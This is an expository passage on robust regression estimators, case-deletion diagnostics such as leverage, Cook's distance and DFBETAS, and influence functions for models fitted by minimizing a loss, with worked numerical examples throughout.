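Welsch's housing model has 14 parameters, so the limit is 1/15, and 34 badly placed tracts out of 506 could be enough. The city of Boston has 132 of the tracts, and Welsch wondered whether it was wise to fit the city and its suburbs together. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) argues more generally that the Krasker–Welsch estimator does not deserve the name "robust", because a small percentage of deviant observations can cause large changes in it.

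I think the objection is right about what these estimators can't do, but it doesn't refute Hampel's result, which concerns only small contamination. An estimator can have finite sensitivity to small contamination without resisting larger amounts, and vice versa. For example, Nagy describes a rank-based estimator of location whose sensitivity at the normal is infinite, although its breakdown point is about 0.24.

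### High-breakdown and redescending estimators

One response was to change what the regression minimizes. Least median of squares minimizes the median of the squared residuals, and least trimmed squares minimizes the sum of roughly the smallest half of them. S-estimators minimize a robust measure of the residuals' spread. If the sample is large enough, all three can withstand nearly 50 per cent bad data, regardless of the number of predictors.

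Their robustness makes these estimators less precise. With normal errors, Yu and colleagues give an efficiency of at most 37 per cent for least median of squares, 29 per cent for a common S-estimator and about 8 per cent for least trimmed squares. The error of least median of squares also shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Least median of squares also has no well-defined influence curve.

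They are also hard to compute, because their objectives have many local minima. A common search draws p cases at random, where p is the number of parameters, fits them exactly, and repeats this to raise the chance that at least one set has no bad cases. If 30 per cent of the data is bad, a 99 per cent chance of drawing such a set takes about 680 draws for 14 parameters and about 260 million for 50.

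Another reply was to let ψ fall back to zero for large residuals. A common choice for such a redescending score is Tukey's bisquare,

ψ(r) = r(1 − (r/k)²)² for |r| ≤ k, and 0 beyond

A case with a residual larger than k has no effect on the fit. With k = 4.685, the estimator is 95 per cent efficient when the errors are normal. However, the loss is no longer convex, so the equation for the coefficients can have several solutions.

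The four-point line shows the problem if we add a case at (1000, 0) and use the bisquare with the scale fixed at 1. At one local minimum, the fitted line has a slope of about 1.41 and the new case gets zero weight. At another, the line has a slope of almost zero and passes through the new case, and (4, 8) gets zero weight. The total losses are close, at 2.21 and 2.38, where each rejected case adds 1 to the loss. An algorithm that starts from the least squares slope, here 0.000045, ends at the second minimum.

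The starting point therefore has to be robust. Yohai's MM-estimator, proposed in 1987, begins with a high-breakdown fit that may be inefficient, estimates the scale from that fit's residuals, and then searches from the same fit for a solution with a redescending ψ. One constant sets the breakdown point in the first two stages and another sets the efficiency in the third.

| Estimator | Breakdown point | Efficiency at the normal |
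|---|---|---|
| Huber regression, cut-off 1.345 | 1/n | 95% |
| Mallows and Schweppe | at most 1/(p + 1) | depends on the weights |
| Least median of squares | near ½ | at most 37% |
| Least trimmed squares | ½ | about 8% |
| S-estimator, bisquare | ½ | 29% |
| MM-estimator, bisquare | ½ | 85% as usually recommended |

An MM-estimator can reach 95 per cent efficiency with the same breakdown point, but Yohai warned that setting the efficiency higher makes it more sensitive to outliers. In *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators*, Gervini and Yohai (2002) instead based the weights on the distribution of residuals from an initial fit. Their estimator can reach full efficiency in large samples, and its breakdown point is at most 1/n lower than that of the initial fit.

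The MM-estimator's influence curve is still unbounded. A redescending ψ removes the influence of cases with large residuals, but a case with remote predictor values and a moderate residual has an influence proportional to its distance. The estimator can therefore exceed Hampel's cap on influence even though it can withstand almost half the data being bad.

Some later estimators have both properties. In *Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators*, He, Simpson and Wang combined position weights with redescending scores from t distributions. The breakdown points of their estimators do not depend on the number of predictors, and reach ½ with the score of the Cauchy distribution, the longest-tailed t distribution in common use. Because the fit maximizes a likelihood, an algorithm can compare solutions and discard the undesirable ones.

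## Deleting one case from a regression: leverage, Cook's distance and DFBETAS

Unlike a robust estimator, ordinary least squares gives no protection against bad cases, but an analyst can still find out which cases the fit depends on by deleting each one in turn and seeing what changes. The analyst can calculate the exact result of each deletion from the original fit, without refitting.

### The hat matrix and leverage

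Put the predictors of the n cases in the rows of a matrix X, with one column for each of the p coefficients, and the responses in a column y. (If the model has an intercept, one column of X consists of ones.) The least squares coefficients are θ̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, so the fitted values are

ŷ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ y

The matrix in front of y is the hat matrix, a name that Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit to John Tukey. It turns y into ŷ, or "y-hat". The entry in row i and column j is the weight of case j's response in case i's fitted value. The diagonal entries are the leverages,

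h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where x holds the predictors of the case in question. If a case has leverage 0.6, raising its response by 1 raises its own fitted value by 0.6.

The formula for the leverage h does not contain the response y. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015) notes that the leverages are therefore the same whether the response is economic mobility or Bigfoot sightings.

Multiplying the hat matrix by itself gives the same matrix, because fitting a model to its own fitted values changes nothing. Each leverage is therefore the sum of the squares of the entries in its row. Since that sum includes the leverage's own square, the leverage is at least as large as its square and must lie between 0 and 1. The leverages add up to p, so their average is p/n. Hoaglin and Welsch recommend from experience examining closely any case with leverage above 2p/n. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear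 Regression Diagnostics*, add the theoretical result that roughly one case in twenty exceeds this limit if the predictors follow a normal distribution.

When a case has leverage h = 1, its fitted value always equals its response. The model in effect uses one coefficient just to fit that case, and without it the remaining data no longer determine all the coefficients.

For a line through the origin, a point's leverage h is its x² divided by the sum of the squared x-values. The leverages of the four points (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 8) are 1/30, 4/30, 9/30 and 16/30, which add up to 1. The limit 2p/n is ½, and only (4, 8) is above it.

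A plot reveals the remote cases when there are one or two predictors, but they are harder to find when there are more, because a case can be remote without having an extreme value on any single predictor. Hoaglin and Welsch give an example in which they predict the strength of ten wooden beams from specific gravity and moisture content. Most of the lighter beams are moist and most of the heavier ones are dry, but beam 4 is light and dry. Neither of its values is the most extreme in the data, yet its leverage is 0.604, the highest of the ten and just above the limit of 0.6. Without beam 4, it would be much harder to separate the effects of the two predictors.

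### The exact effect of a deletion

Deleting a case with predictors x and response y changes XᵀX to XᵀX − xxᵀ and Xᵀy to Xᵀy − xy. The matrix xxᵀ has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of the single column x. For a change of this kind, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse in terms of the old one:

(XᵀX − xxᵀ)⁻¹ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ + (XᵀX)⁻¹xxᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹ / (1 − h)

One can check this by multiplying the right-hand side by XᵀX − xxᵀ, which gives the identity matrix. Now multiply it instead by Xᵀy − xy to get the coefficients without the case, θ̂₍₋₎. Since xᵀθ̂ is the fitted value ŷ,

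θ̂₍₋₎ = θ̂ − (XᵀX)⁻¹x · y + (XᵀX)⁻¹x · (ŷ − hy)/(1 − h)

The two terms after θ̂ combine, the hy cancels, and with r = y − ŷ for the residual the result is

θ̂ − θ̂₍₋₎ = (XᵀX)⁻¹x · r / (1 − h)

This identity holds for any data set and any case with h below 1, however large the change, and it requires no assumption about the errors. The derivative with respect to the case's weight leads to the same expression without the divisor 1 − h.

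We divide by 1 − h because the case pulls the fitted line towards itself, which makes its residual too small. Suppose we fit the line without the case, then add a case at the same x whose response lies exactly on that line. The fit does not change. If we then move this response to its actual value y, the fitted value moves by a fraction h of that distance, and the residual is the remaining fraction 1 − h. Dividing r by 1 − h therefore gives the case's error from the line fitted without it.

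For (4, 8), r = 2 and h = 16/30, so the error at this point when the line is fitted without it is 2/(14/30) = 30/7, or about 4.29. Deleting the point lowers the slope by (4/30) × (30/7) = 4/7, from 1.5 to 13/14. Refitting the line to the other three points gives the same slope, since their products xy add up to 13 and their squares x² to 14.

For these beams, the residual alone predicts this change poorly. Beams 1 and 6 have residuals of almost the same size, 0.444 and 0.450. The moisture coefficient is −0.27 with all ten beams, −0.07 without beam 1 and −0.30 without beam 6, whose leverage is only 0.148. Beam 4 has a residual of only 0.167, but deleting it changes the coefficient to −0.39.

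### Cook's distance

The deletion formula gives p changes for every case, one per coefficient, and they come in different units. Cook combined them into one number by measuring the change against the confidence region for the coefficients. With normal errors, this region is an ellipsoid centred on θ̂. It contains every θ* for which

(θ* − θ̂)ᵀXᵀX(θ* − θ̂) / (ps²) ≤ F

where s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p, and F is a percentage point of the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. Cook's distance D is the left-hand side with θ̂₍₋₎ in place of θ*. If D equals the median of that F distribution, deleting the case moves the estimate to the edge of the 50 per cent confidence region. In an uncomplicated analysis, Cook would like every deletion to keep the estimate well within the 10 per cent region.

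Substituting the deletion formula turns D into

D = (t²/p) · h/(1 − h), where t = r / (s√(1 − h))

t is the studentized residual, the residual divided by its standard error. The square root appears because the variance of a residual is σ²(1 − h), where σ² is the variance of the errors. Residuals therefore tend to be smaller at remote cases. The variance of a fitted value is σ²h, so h/(1 − h) is the ratio of the fitted value's variance to the residual's. D is large when the case is an outlier, remote, or moderately both.

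Cook introduced the measure by asking which of four cases matters most. The cases have different studentized residuals and residual variances, and the error variance is 1.

| Studentized residual t | Variance of the residual, 1 − h | Leverage h | t² | h/(1 − h) | pD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.732 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 5.196 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 27 | ⅓ | 9 |

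With three coefficients and n − p = 24, every case in the table has D = 3, so deleting any one of them moves the estimate to the edge of the 95 per cent confidence region. (The last case could not occur with n − p = 24, because t² can never exceed n − p.) The cases matter for different reasons, however. An analyst could reject the last two as outliers in the response, but not the first two, which matter because of their positions among the predictors.

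Cook also applied the measure to data J. W. Longley had published on total employment from 1947 to 1962, with six economic variables as predictors.

| Year | Studentized residual, absolute value | h/(1 − h) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 1.64 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| 1956 | 1.83 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 1962 | 1.21 | 2.21 | 0.47 |

The year 1956 has the largest studentized residual and 1962 has the largest variance ratio, but 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, has the largest D. An analyst who checked only the largest value of each component would have missed it. Cook put the estimate without 1951 at the edge of a 35 per cent confidence region, although the F distribution with 7 and 9 degrees of freedom gives closer to 26 per cent.

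In his other example, with 13 cases, neither the case with the largest studentized residual (D = 0.08) nor the case with the largest variance ratio (D = 0.02) has much influence on the fit.

For (4, 8), s² is 10.5/3 = 3.5, so t² is 4/(3.5 × 14/30) ≈ 2.45. The variance ratio is 16/14, so D ≈ 2.80. With 1 and 3 degrees of freedom, this is the edge of an 81 per cent confidence region. The point (2, 1) is the same distance from the line, but its D is only 0.20.

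### One coefficient or one fitted value at a time

D is an overall measure, so it doesn't show which coefficients have moved or in which direction. This matters to an economist who wants to know the effect of income and has included the other predictors only as controls. For this purpose Welsch and Kuh divided the change in each coefficient by an estimate of that coefficient's standard error:

DFBETAS = (θ̂ⱼ − θ̂ⱼ₍₋₎) / (s₍₋₎ √[(XᵀX)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ)

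Here j is the coefficient and s₍₋₎ is the residual standard deviation from the fit without the case. Their corresponding measure for the case's own fitted value, DFFITS, is

DFFITS = (ŷ − ŷ₍₋₎) / (s₍₋₎√h)

The change in the numerator is hr/(1 − h). Welsch and Kuh multiplied the ratio by √((n − p)/p) to make data sets of different sizes comparable. Later definitions omit this factor.

Neither measure requires a refit, because s₍₋₎ also follows from the original fit:

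(n − p − 1)s₍₋₎² = (n − p)s² − r²/(1 − h)

Using s₍₋₎ instead of s prevents an outlier from inflating the standard error used to scale its own effect. Without (4, 8), the variance estimate falls from 3.5 to 0.96. DFBETAS for this point is the change in slope, 4/7, divided by √(0.964/30), which is about 3.19, so the slope moves by more than three standard errors.

| Point | Leverage | Slope without it | D | DFBETAS |
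|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.03 | 1.48 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| (2, 1) | 0.13 | 1.65 | 0.20 | −0.49 |
| (3, 3) | 0.30 | 1.71 | 0.39 | −0.61 |
| (4, 8) | 0.53 | 0.93 | 2.80 | 3.19 |

The residual of (4, 8) divided by its standard error is 1.56 if we use s and 2.98 if we use s₍₋₎. If the errors are normal, the second ratio follows a t distribution with n − p − 1 degrees of freedom, here 2, so 2.98 is not significant at the 5 per cent level. A test for outliers would therefore not flag (4, 8), even though this point determines much of the slope.

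With a single coefficient and positive x, DFFITS equals DFBETAS. In general, the square of DFFITS is pD with s₍₋₎² in place of s², so DFFITS contains much the same information as Cook's distance but also keeps the sign of the change. Cook proved that the fitted value at the deleted case moves at least as far as any other prediction or any single coefficient, when each is measured in units of its own standard error. So if DFFITS is small, no prediction or coefficient has moved far relative to its standard error. A large DFFITS means that some combination of the coefficients has moved, but every DFBETAS can still be small when the predictors are strongly correlated, because each coefficient then has a large standard error.

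Welsch and Kuh tried these measures on the savings rates of 50 countries, averaged over the 1960s. The predictors were the shares of the population under 15 and over 75, disposable income per head, and the growth rate of that income. With five coefficients, the leverage limit is 0.20. Libya and the United States were far above it, and Japan and Ireland slightly above. Zambia and Chile had the largest residuals.

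Deleting Libya or Japan changed the coefficients most, by up to about one standard error. Every country with a large effect on the coefficients had a studentized residual below 2, so a search for large residuals would have missed them all. The United States had high leverage but hardly affected the coefficients, because its savings rate was in line with the other countries'. Such a case can make the estimates more precise. Zambia had a large effect on its own fitted value but not on the coefficients overall, while the reverse was true of Ireland.

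After the analysis singled out Japan, the economist who had collected the data told Welsch and Kuh that he had found an error in the Japanese figures. The corrected figures were closer to those of most other countries.

### Masking

Deleting one case at a time can miss unusual cases that lie close together, because the ones that remain still pull the fitted line toward them. Statisticians call this masking.

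Suppose the small data set contains (4, 8) twice. The slope is then 77/46, or about 1.67. Deleting one copy lowers it to 1.5, and deleting both lowers it to 0.93.

| Deletion | Change in slope | Leverage of each copy before deletion | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 8) from the original four points | 0.57 | 0.53 | 2.80 |
| One of two copies | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Both copies | 0.75 | 0.35 | not a single-case measure |

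Each copy's leverage is below the limit of 0.4, and its D is barely higher than the 0.38 of (3, 3). According to lecture notes from Dalhousie University, if r cases have the same predictors, none of them can have a leverage above 1/r. Five identical cases therefore have leverages of at most 0.2 each, however remote they are.

Welsch and Kuh found masking in their own data. When they removed Libya and recalculated everything, Jamaica, which had not stood out before, became a prominent leverage point and the largest single influence on the coefficients. Libya's income had grown by 16.7 per cent a year and Jamaica's by 10.2 per cent, while no other country exceeded 8.3 per cent. Jamaica's growth rate looked less extreme while Libya was in the data.

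The original fit did contain a clue. If case k is deleted, the leverage of case l rises according to

1 − h(l without k) = (1 − h(l)) · (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two residuals, which depends only on the hat matrix. For the two copies of (4, 8), ρ² is 0.28, and deleting one raises the leverage of the other from 0.35 to 0.53. Among the 50 countries, the pair with the highest ρ² was Libya and Jamaica, at 0.173. Welsch and Kuh suggest looking through these correlations for groups of cases that belong together.

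An exact formula also exists for deleting a whole set of cases S at once:

θ̂ − θ̂₍₋S₎ = (XᵀX)⁻¹X_Sᵀ(I − K)⁻¹r_S

Here X_S and r_S hold the predictors and residuals of the cases in the set, and K is the submatrix of the hat matrix for those cases. The calculation is quick for one set, but the number of possible sets grows rapidly with their size. Fifty countries form 1,225 pairs, about 2.1 million groups of five and more than 10 billion groups of ten. Minitab's *Multiple case Cook's distance* program covers all pairs and triplets if the data set is small enough, and otherwise only subsets of up to ten cases that the user selects.

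Deleting the worst case, recalculating and repeating worked for Libya and Jamaica, but Welsch and Kuh warn that this does not fully solve the problem. In the data with two copies of (4, 8), the first case deleted would have to be one that no measure marks as unusual. High-breakdown regression avoids this by starting from a fit that a group of bad cases cannot determine.

### How large is too large

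Statisticians have proposed many cutoffs for these measures, and they disagree about what a cutoff should do. Some cutoffs compare the change from deleting a case with the uncertainty of the estimate, including Cook's confidence regions and the fixed limits of 1 and 0.5 for D. Others adjust for the sample size. The 1980 book by David Belsley, Kuh and Welsch recommends 2 as a general cutoff for DFBETAS and 2/√n as a size-adjusted one, according to the documentation for the statistics program SAS.

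Cutoffs are adjusted for sample size because any one case matters less in a large sample. For a case of average leverage, h = p/n, D is t²/(n − p), which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. In a sample of 1,000, such a case could exceed D = 1 only with a studentized residual above 30. With a cutoff of 4/(n − p), it needs only |t| above 2, which happens about 5 per cent of the time with normal errors. The size-adjusted cutoffs therefore flag some cases in almost every large data set, even when nothing is wrong with the data.

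Camilleri, Alter and Cribbie (2024), in *Identifying Influential Observations in Multiple Regression*, measured how often this happens. They simulated normal data with 25 to 1,000 cases and one, three or six predictors, and counted the share of cases above each cutoff. They counted both in a single pass through the data and by repeatedly deleting the most extreme case and refitting until no case exceeded the cutoff. In the table, k is the number of predictors, excluding the intercept.

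| Cutoff | Share of cases marked, single pass | Share marked, repeated deletion |
|---|---|---|
| D above 1 or 0.5 | under 1% | under 1% |
| D above 4/(n − k − 1) | 5–7% | 12–15% |
| DFFITS above 2 | under 1% | under 1% |
| DFFITS above 2√(k/n) | 7–17% | 20–90% |
| DFBETAS above 1 or 2 | under 1% | under 1% |
| DFBETAS above 2/√n | 12–30% | 37–100% |

The DFBETAS rates are higher partly because each case has a value for every coefficient, and so more chances to exceed the cutoff. Repeated deletion flags still more cases because each removal reduces the spread of the remaining data, so previously unremarkable cases become extreme. An analyst who applied the 2/√n rule mechanically with six predictors could delete almost the whole sample.

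The simulated data contained no planted errors, so these figures are false-alarm rates. They don't measure how many damaging cases the stricter cutoffs would miss. A cutoff that flags almost nothing in clean data may also flag very little in data with errors.

Camilleri and colleagues credit the cutoffs D > 1 and D > 4/(n − k − 1) to Cook's 1977 article, but it contains neither. In the Longley data, the cutoff determines which years are flagged. A cutoff of 1 flags none, 0.5 flags only 1951, and 4/(n − k − 1), which is 0.44 here, flags 1951 and 1962. Cook's 10 per cent region, whose edge is at about 0.37, flags the same two years.

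Carnegie Mellon University points out that comparing D with an F distribution is not a significance test and that the 10 per cent cutoff is arbitrary. The F distribution describes the distance between an estimate and the true coefficients, whereas D measures the distance between the estimates with and without one case. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, later studied minor perturbations of the model instead of deletion.

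Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, called the number of measures "bewilderingly large" and argued that three measures and some graphs were enough. Hoaglin and Welsch preferred to look at leverages and studentized residuals separately, and to use the change in the coefficients or the fit only to decide whether an exceptional case distorted the regression. They treated the results as clues to follow up, not as automatic grounds for discarding a case. Welsch and Kuh saw another risk in automatic deletion, because an analyst who can calculate how each case affects R², the share of variance the model explains, can also delete cases just to raise it.

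## The upweighting formula for models fitted by minimizing a loss

The exact deletion formula for regression exists because the least squares coefficients have an explicit formula. Most other estimators have no such formula. For example, a computer fits a logistic regression by reducing the average loss step by step, and it has to repeat the search after a deletion. But the derivative of the fit with respect to one point's weight has an explicit formula if the loss is smooth and curves upward at its minimum.

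As before, R(θ) is the average training loss, θ̂ its minimizer and H its Hessian at θ̂. Adding εL(z, θ) to R moves the minimizer, and the rate at which it starts to move is

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂) at ε = 0

where ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the point's own loss.

### What the formula requires

The parameters θ̂ must minimize R exactly, so that ∇R(θ̂) = 0. The losses must have continuous second derivatives near θ̂, and H must be positive definite.

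The derivative may not exist if the Hessian is not positive definite. Suppose the average loss is θ⁴, whose second derivative is zero at its minimum, θ = 0. If we add ε times a loss with slope −1, the new minimum solves 4θ³ = ε. A weight of one thousandth moves the minimum by 0.063, and a weight of one millionth still moves it by 0.0063. The movement per unit of weight grows without limit as ε shrinks, so the minimum has no derivative with respect to ε at ε = 0.

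A penalty on the size of the parameters removes flat directions like this one. Adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared parameters raises the curvature by λ in every direction. Koh and Liang treat any such penalty as part of L.

*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) also assumes that the gradients and third derivatives are bounded. The formula holds without this assumption, for instance in least squares, where the gradients can be arbitrarily large. These bounds help to limit the error when the change in weight is finite.

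These conditions concern only the neighbourhood of θ̂, so the loss could have another minimum elsewhere. The formula would then describe how the minimum at θ̂ moves, while a new training run might end up at the other one. Strict convexity rules out a second minimum. If every individual loss is convex and no weight becomes negative, the reweighted loss is also convex, so it can't have a separate second minimum.

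### The derivation

At the minimum of the reweighted loss, the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

Because θ̂ is an exact minimum of R, it solves this equation at ε = 0. The implicit function theorem guarantees that a solution still exists when ε is slightly different from zero, and that it changes smoothly with ε, if the left-hand side has continuous derivatives and its matrix of derivatives with respect to θ is invertible at the known solution.

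The left-hand side consists of first derivatives of the loss, so its derivatives are second derivatives of the loss, which are continuous by assumption. At ε = 0, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to θ is H, which is invertible because it is positive definite. Each small ε therefore has exactly one solution θ(ε) near θ̂. Because H is positive definite, the curvature also stays upward in every direction when ε is small, so θ(ε) is a minimum.

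Now differentiate the equation with respect to ε, remembering that θ moves as well:

[∇²R(θ) + ε∇²L(z, θ)] · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0

At ε = 0 the bracket equals H, and multiplying by H⁻¹ gives the formula. For the point (4, 8) in the four-point data, the gradient is −8 and H is 7.5. The derivative is therefore 8/7.5, or about 1.07, so more weight on this point makes the line steeper.

Koh and Liang use a Taylor expansion instead, which they describe as not fully rigorous. On the way they obtain

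θ(ε) − θ̂ ≈ −ε[H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)]⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

and then drop the term ε∇²L, which represents the point's own contribution to the change in curvature. This makes no difference to the derivative, but it does matter when ε is as large as −1/n.

### The loss on a test point

An analyst often cares more about a prediction than about the parameters. By the chain rule, the loss on a test point changes at the rate

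dL(z_test, θ)/dε = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

If this is negative, extra weight on the training point z reduces the test loss, so z helps with this prediction. A positive value means that z makes the prediction worse. The product of H⁻¹ and the test point's gradient is the same for every training point, so the analyst has to calculate it only once. (Some papers define influence as the effect of removing a point and use the sum of the losses instead of the mean. Their formula has no minus sign, and they don't multiply by 1/n afterwards.)

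At the test point (5, 6), the four-point line predicts 7.5, so the loss is ½(1.5)² = 1.125 and its gradient is 7.5. This gradient happens to equal H, so the influence of each training point on the test loss is that point's gradient with the sign reversed: 0.5 for (1, 2), −4 for (2, 1), −4.5 for (3, 3) and 8 for (4, 8). The line is too high at the test point, so upweighting (2, 1) or (3, 3) reduces the test loss by lowering the line, while upweighting (4, 8) raises the line and increases the loss the most.

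### The link to the influence curve

Hampel's influence curve also reduces the weights of the existing points. With a fraction t of the probability moved to z, the condition for a minimum becomes

(1 − t)∇R(θ) + t∇L(z, θ) = 0

Li and colleagues differentiate this at t = 0 and get

−∇R(θ̂) + ∇L(z, θ̂) + H · dθ/dt = 0

The first term comes from reducing the weight on the existing points. It is zero because their gradients sum to zero at the minimum, so upweighting a point and moving probability to it have the same derivative, −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). This is Hampel's formula for an M-estimator, with −∇L as the score and the sample in place of the population. The formula also applies to a point outside the sample, such as (10, 0), where it gives the −20 found earlier.

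The cancellation depends on θ̂ being an exact minimum. If training stops early, as it usually does for deep networks, the first term remains and the two derivatives differ.

### Logistic regression and nearest neighbours

Logistic regression predicts one of two labels, y = 1 or y = −1. The probability of label y at x is σ(yθᵀx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The gradient of the loss is then −q·y·x, and Koh and Liang write the influence on a test loss as

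−y_test·y · q_test · q · x_testᵀH⁻¹x

The factor q acts like the size of a residual. A training point has q = 0.01 if the model assigns its correct label a probability of 0.99, and q = 0.8 if the model assigns that label a probability of 0.2. All else being equal, a point with q = 0.8 has 80 times the influence of a point with q = 0.01.

A simpler way to explain a prediction is to show the training points nearest to the test point. If all the vectors have the same length, these are the points with the largest inner product x_testᵀx. The influence formula also includes the factor q and puts H⁻¹ inside the inner product.

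H⁻¹ can change the sign of the inner product. For example, if images have two pixels that are usually bright together, H might have 1s on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Suppose the pixels are (1, 0.2) in the test image and (0.2, 1) in a training image with the same label. Their ordinary inner product is 0.4, which suggests that the training image helps the prediction. With H⁻¹ included, it is about −2.8, so the training image harms the prediction. Fitting the training image raises the coefficient of the second pixel. The coefficient of the first pixel then has to fall to keep the predictions for the other images about the same, and the prediction for the test image depends mostly on that coefficient.

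Koh and Liang found many such cases when they trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images can't be negative either. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 therefore appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7, and every training 1 appeared to hurt. The full formula showed that many of the 7s were harmful. Leaving out q instead made many training images appear to have a large influence when their true influence was close to zero.

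H also measures how sharply the loss on the other data rises when the parameters change. If few of the other points vary in the direction of a point's gradient, the parameters can move in that direction without raising the loss on the other data much, so the point has more influence, as a remote case does in regression.

### Removing a point

Removing a point z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the formula predicts that the parameters change by H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)/n. For the four-point line, this is the point's gradient divided by 30. The table compares these predictions with the results of refitting, for both the slope and the loss at the test point (5, 6).

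| Point removed | Leverage h | Predicted change in slope | Actual change in slope | Actual ÷ predicted | Predicted change in test loss | Actual change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.03 | −0.017 | −0.017 | 1.03 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| (2, 1) | 0.13 | 0.133 | 0.154 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| (3, 3) | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.214 | 1.43 | 1.13 | 2.18 |
| (4, 8) | 0.53 | −0.267 | −0.571 | 2.14 | −2.00 | −0.20 |

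The formula underestimates every change in slope by a factor of exactly 1/(1 − h). The error is negligible for (1, 2), but for (4, 8) the prediction is less than half the true change.

Welsch and Kuh explain the gap by also taking the derivative at zero weight. This equals the derivative at full weight divided by (1 − h)², so for (4, 8) it is 1.22, compared with 0.27 at full weight. A case has more effect per unit of weight when it has little weight, because it then contributes less of the curvature that limits how far the line moves. The actual change of 0.57 lies between the two derivatives, and Welsch and Kuh preferred deletion as a measure partly because it is a compromise between them.

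The predicted change in test loss has another source of error. The formula predicts that removing (4, 8) will reduce the test loss by 2, but the loss starts at 1.125 and cannot fall below zero. The test loss is lowest at a slope of 1.2, and refitting overshoots this to 0.93. A convex test loss lies above its tangent, so a linear prediction would underestimate increases in the loss and overestimate decreases even if it used the correct change in the parameters.

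The prediction also depends on which weights we change. If the other three points share the weight taken from (4, 8), their weights rise from ¼ to ⅓, and removal corresponds to t = −⅓ instead of ε = −¼. The same derivative then predicts a change in slope of −0.356, which is closer to the actual change but still far too small in magnitude.

A Newton step corrects the error in the slope. It replaces the loss on the remaining data with the quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at θ̂, and jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. The resulting change is

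[nH − ∇²L(z, θ̂)]⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

which is the expression from Koh and Liang's derivation at ε = −1/n, before they drop the last term. For (4, 8) it gives −8/(30 − 16) = −0.571, which is exact. As Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) point out in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, this is true for any quadratic loss. The drawback is the cost. The influence formula can use the same inverse Hessian for every deletion, whereas the Newton step generally needs a new one for each set of points removed.

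For losses that are not quadratic, the Newton step is itself an approximation. Consider a logistic regression with only an intercept, fitted to ten yes-or-no outcomes, three of them yes. The fitted intercept is log(3/7). Every point has a leverage of 0.1, so the Newton step is the influence estimate divided by 0.9.

| Removed outcome | Influence estimate | Newton step | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
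| One yes | −0.333 | −0.370 | −0.405 |
| One no | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.154 |

The remaining error arises because the curvature of the logistic loss depends on the fitted probability, which changes as the parameters change. The Newton step is closer in both cases but slightly overshoots in the second.

### A check on handwritten digits

Koh and Liang tested the formula on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression to classify all ten digits, using 55,000 images. The model has 7,840 parameters, one for each combination of the 784 pixels and ten digits.

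Without a penalty, this model would not meet the conditions for the formula. Adding the same numbers to each digit's parameters leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the loss is flat in those directions. Koh and Liang used a penalty of strength 0.01 on the squared parameters, which makes the Hessian positive definite. The penalty also adds curvature that remains when a point is removed, so each point contributes a smaller share of the total curvature.

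Koh and Liang picked a test image that the model had misclassified and calculated the influence of every training image on its loss. For each of the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects, they then retrained the model without that image. The predicted and actual changes in the test loss matched closely, and they report a similar pattern for other test images.

This is good evidence that the formula works for single points in a large, penalized convex model. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the data, because the 500 images were under 1 per cent of the total and Koh and Liang chose them by their predicted influence. This selection would have left out any image whose large effect the formula failed to predict.

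### Removing a group

The influence formula predicts that removing a group changes the parameters by the sum of the changes for its members. But each removal makes the remaining members more influential, which the sum doesn't account for. For the data set with two copies of (4, 8), the formula predicts that removing both lowers the slope by 0.23, but the actual drop is 0.75. The exact drops from removing each copy alone add up to only 0.35.

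Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derived the correction for k copies of one point in a class of models that includes logistic regression. The Newton step is the influence estimate divided by 1 − kh, where h is the leverage of each copy. The same algebra holds for least squares. With two copies and h = 0.348, the divisor is 0.304, so an influence estimate of 0.23 becomes a Newton step of 0.75.

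*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) gives the general reason why the error grows with group size. The influence estimate is the first term of a series in the change of weight. For one point out of n, the second term is of order 1/n², which is negligible when n is large. For a group of k points, it is of order k²/n². Doubling the group therefore at most doubles the first term but can quadruple the second.

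Koh and colleagues measured the formula's error for logistic regression on five data sets. For each, they formed 1,700 groups containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training points. Most groups consisted of similar points, such as images with nearly the same features, to test the formula on hard cases. The errors were often large, and the formula usually underestimated the effect. The main exception was groups whose removal reduced the test loss, which is consistent with the convexity of that loss. The formula still ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

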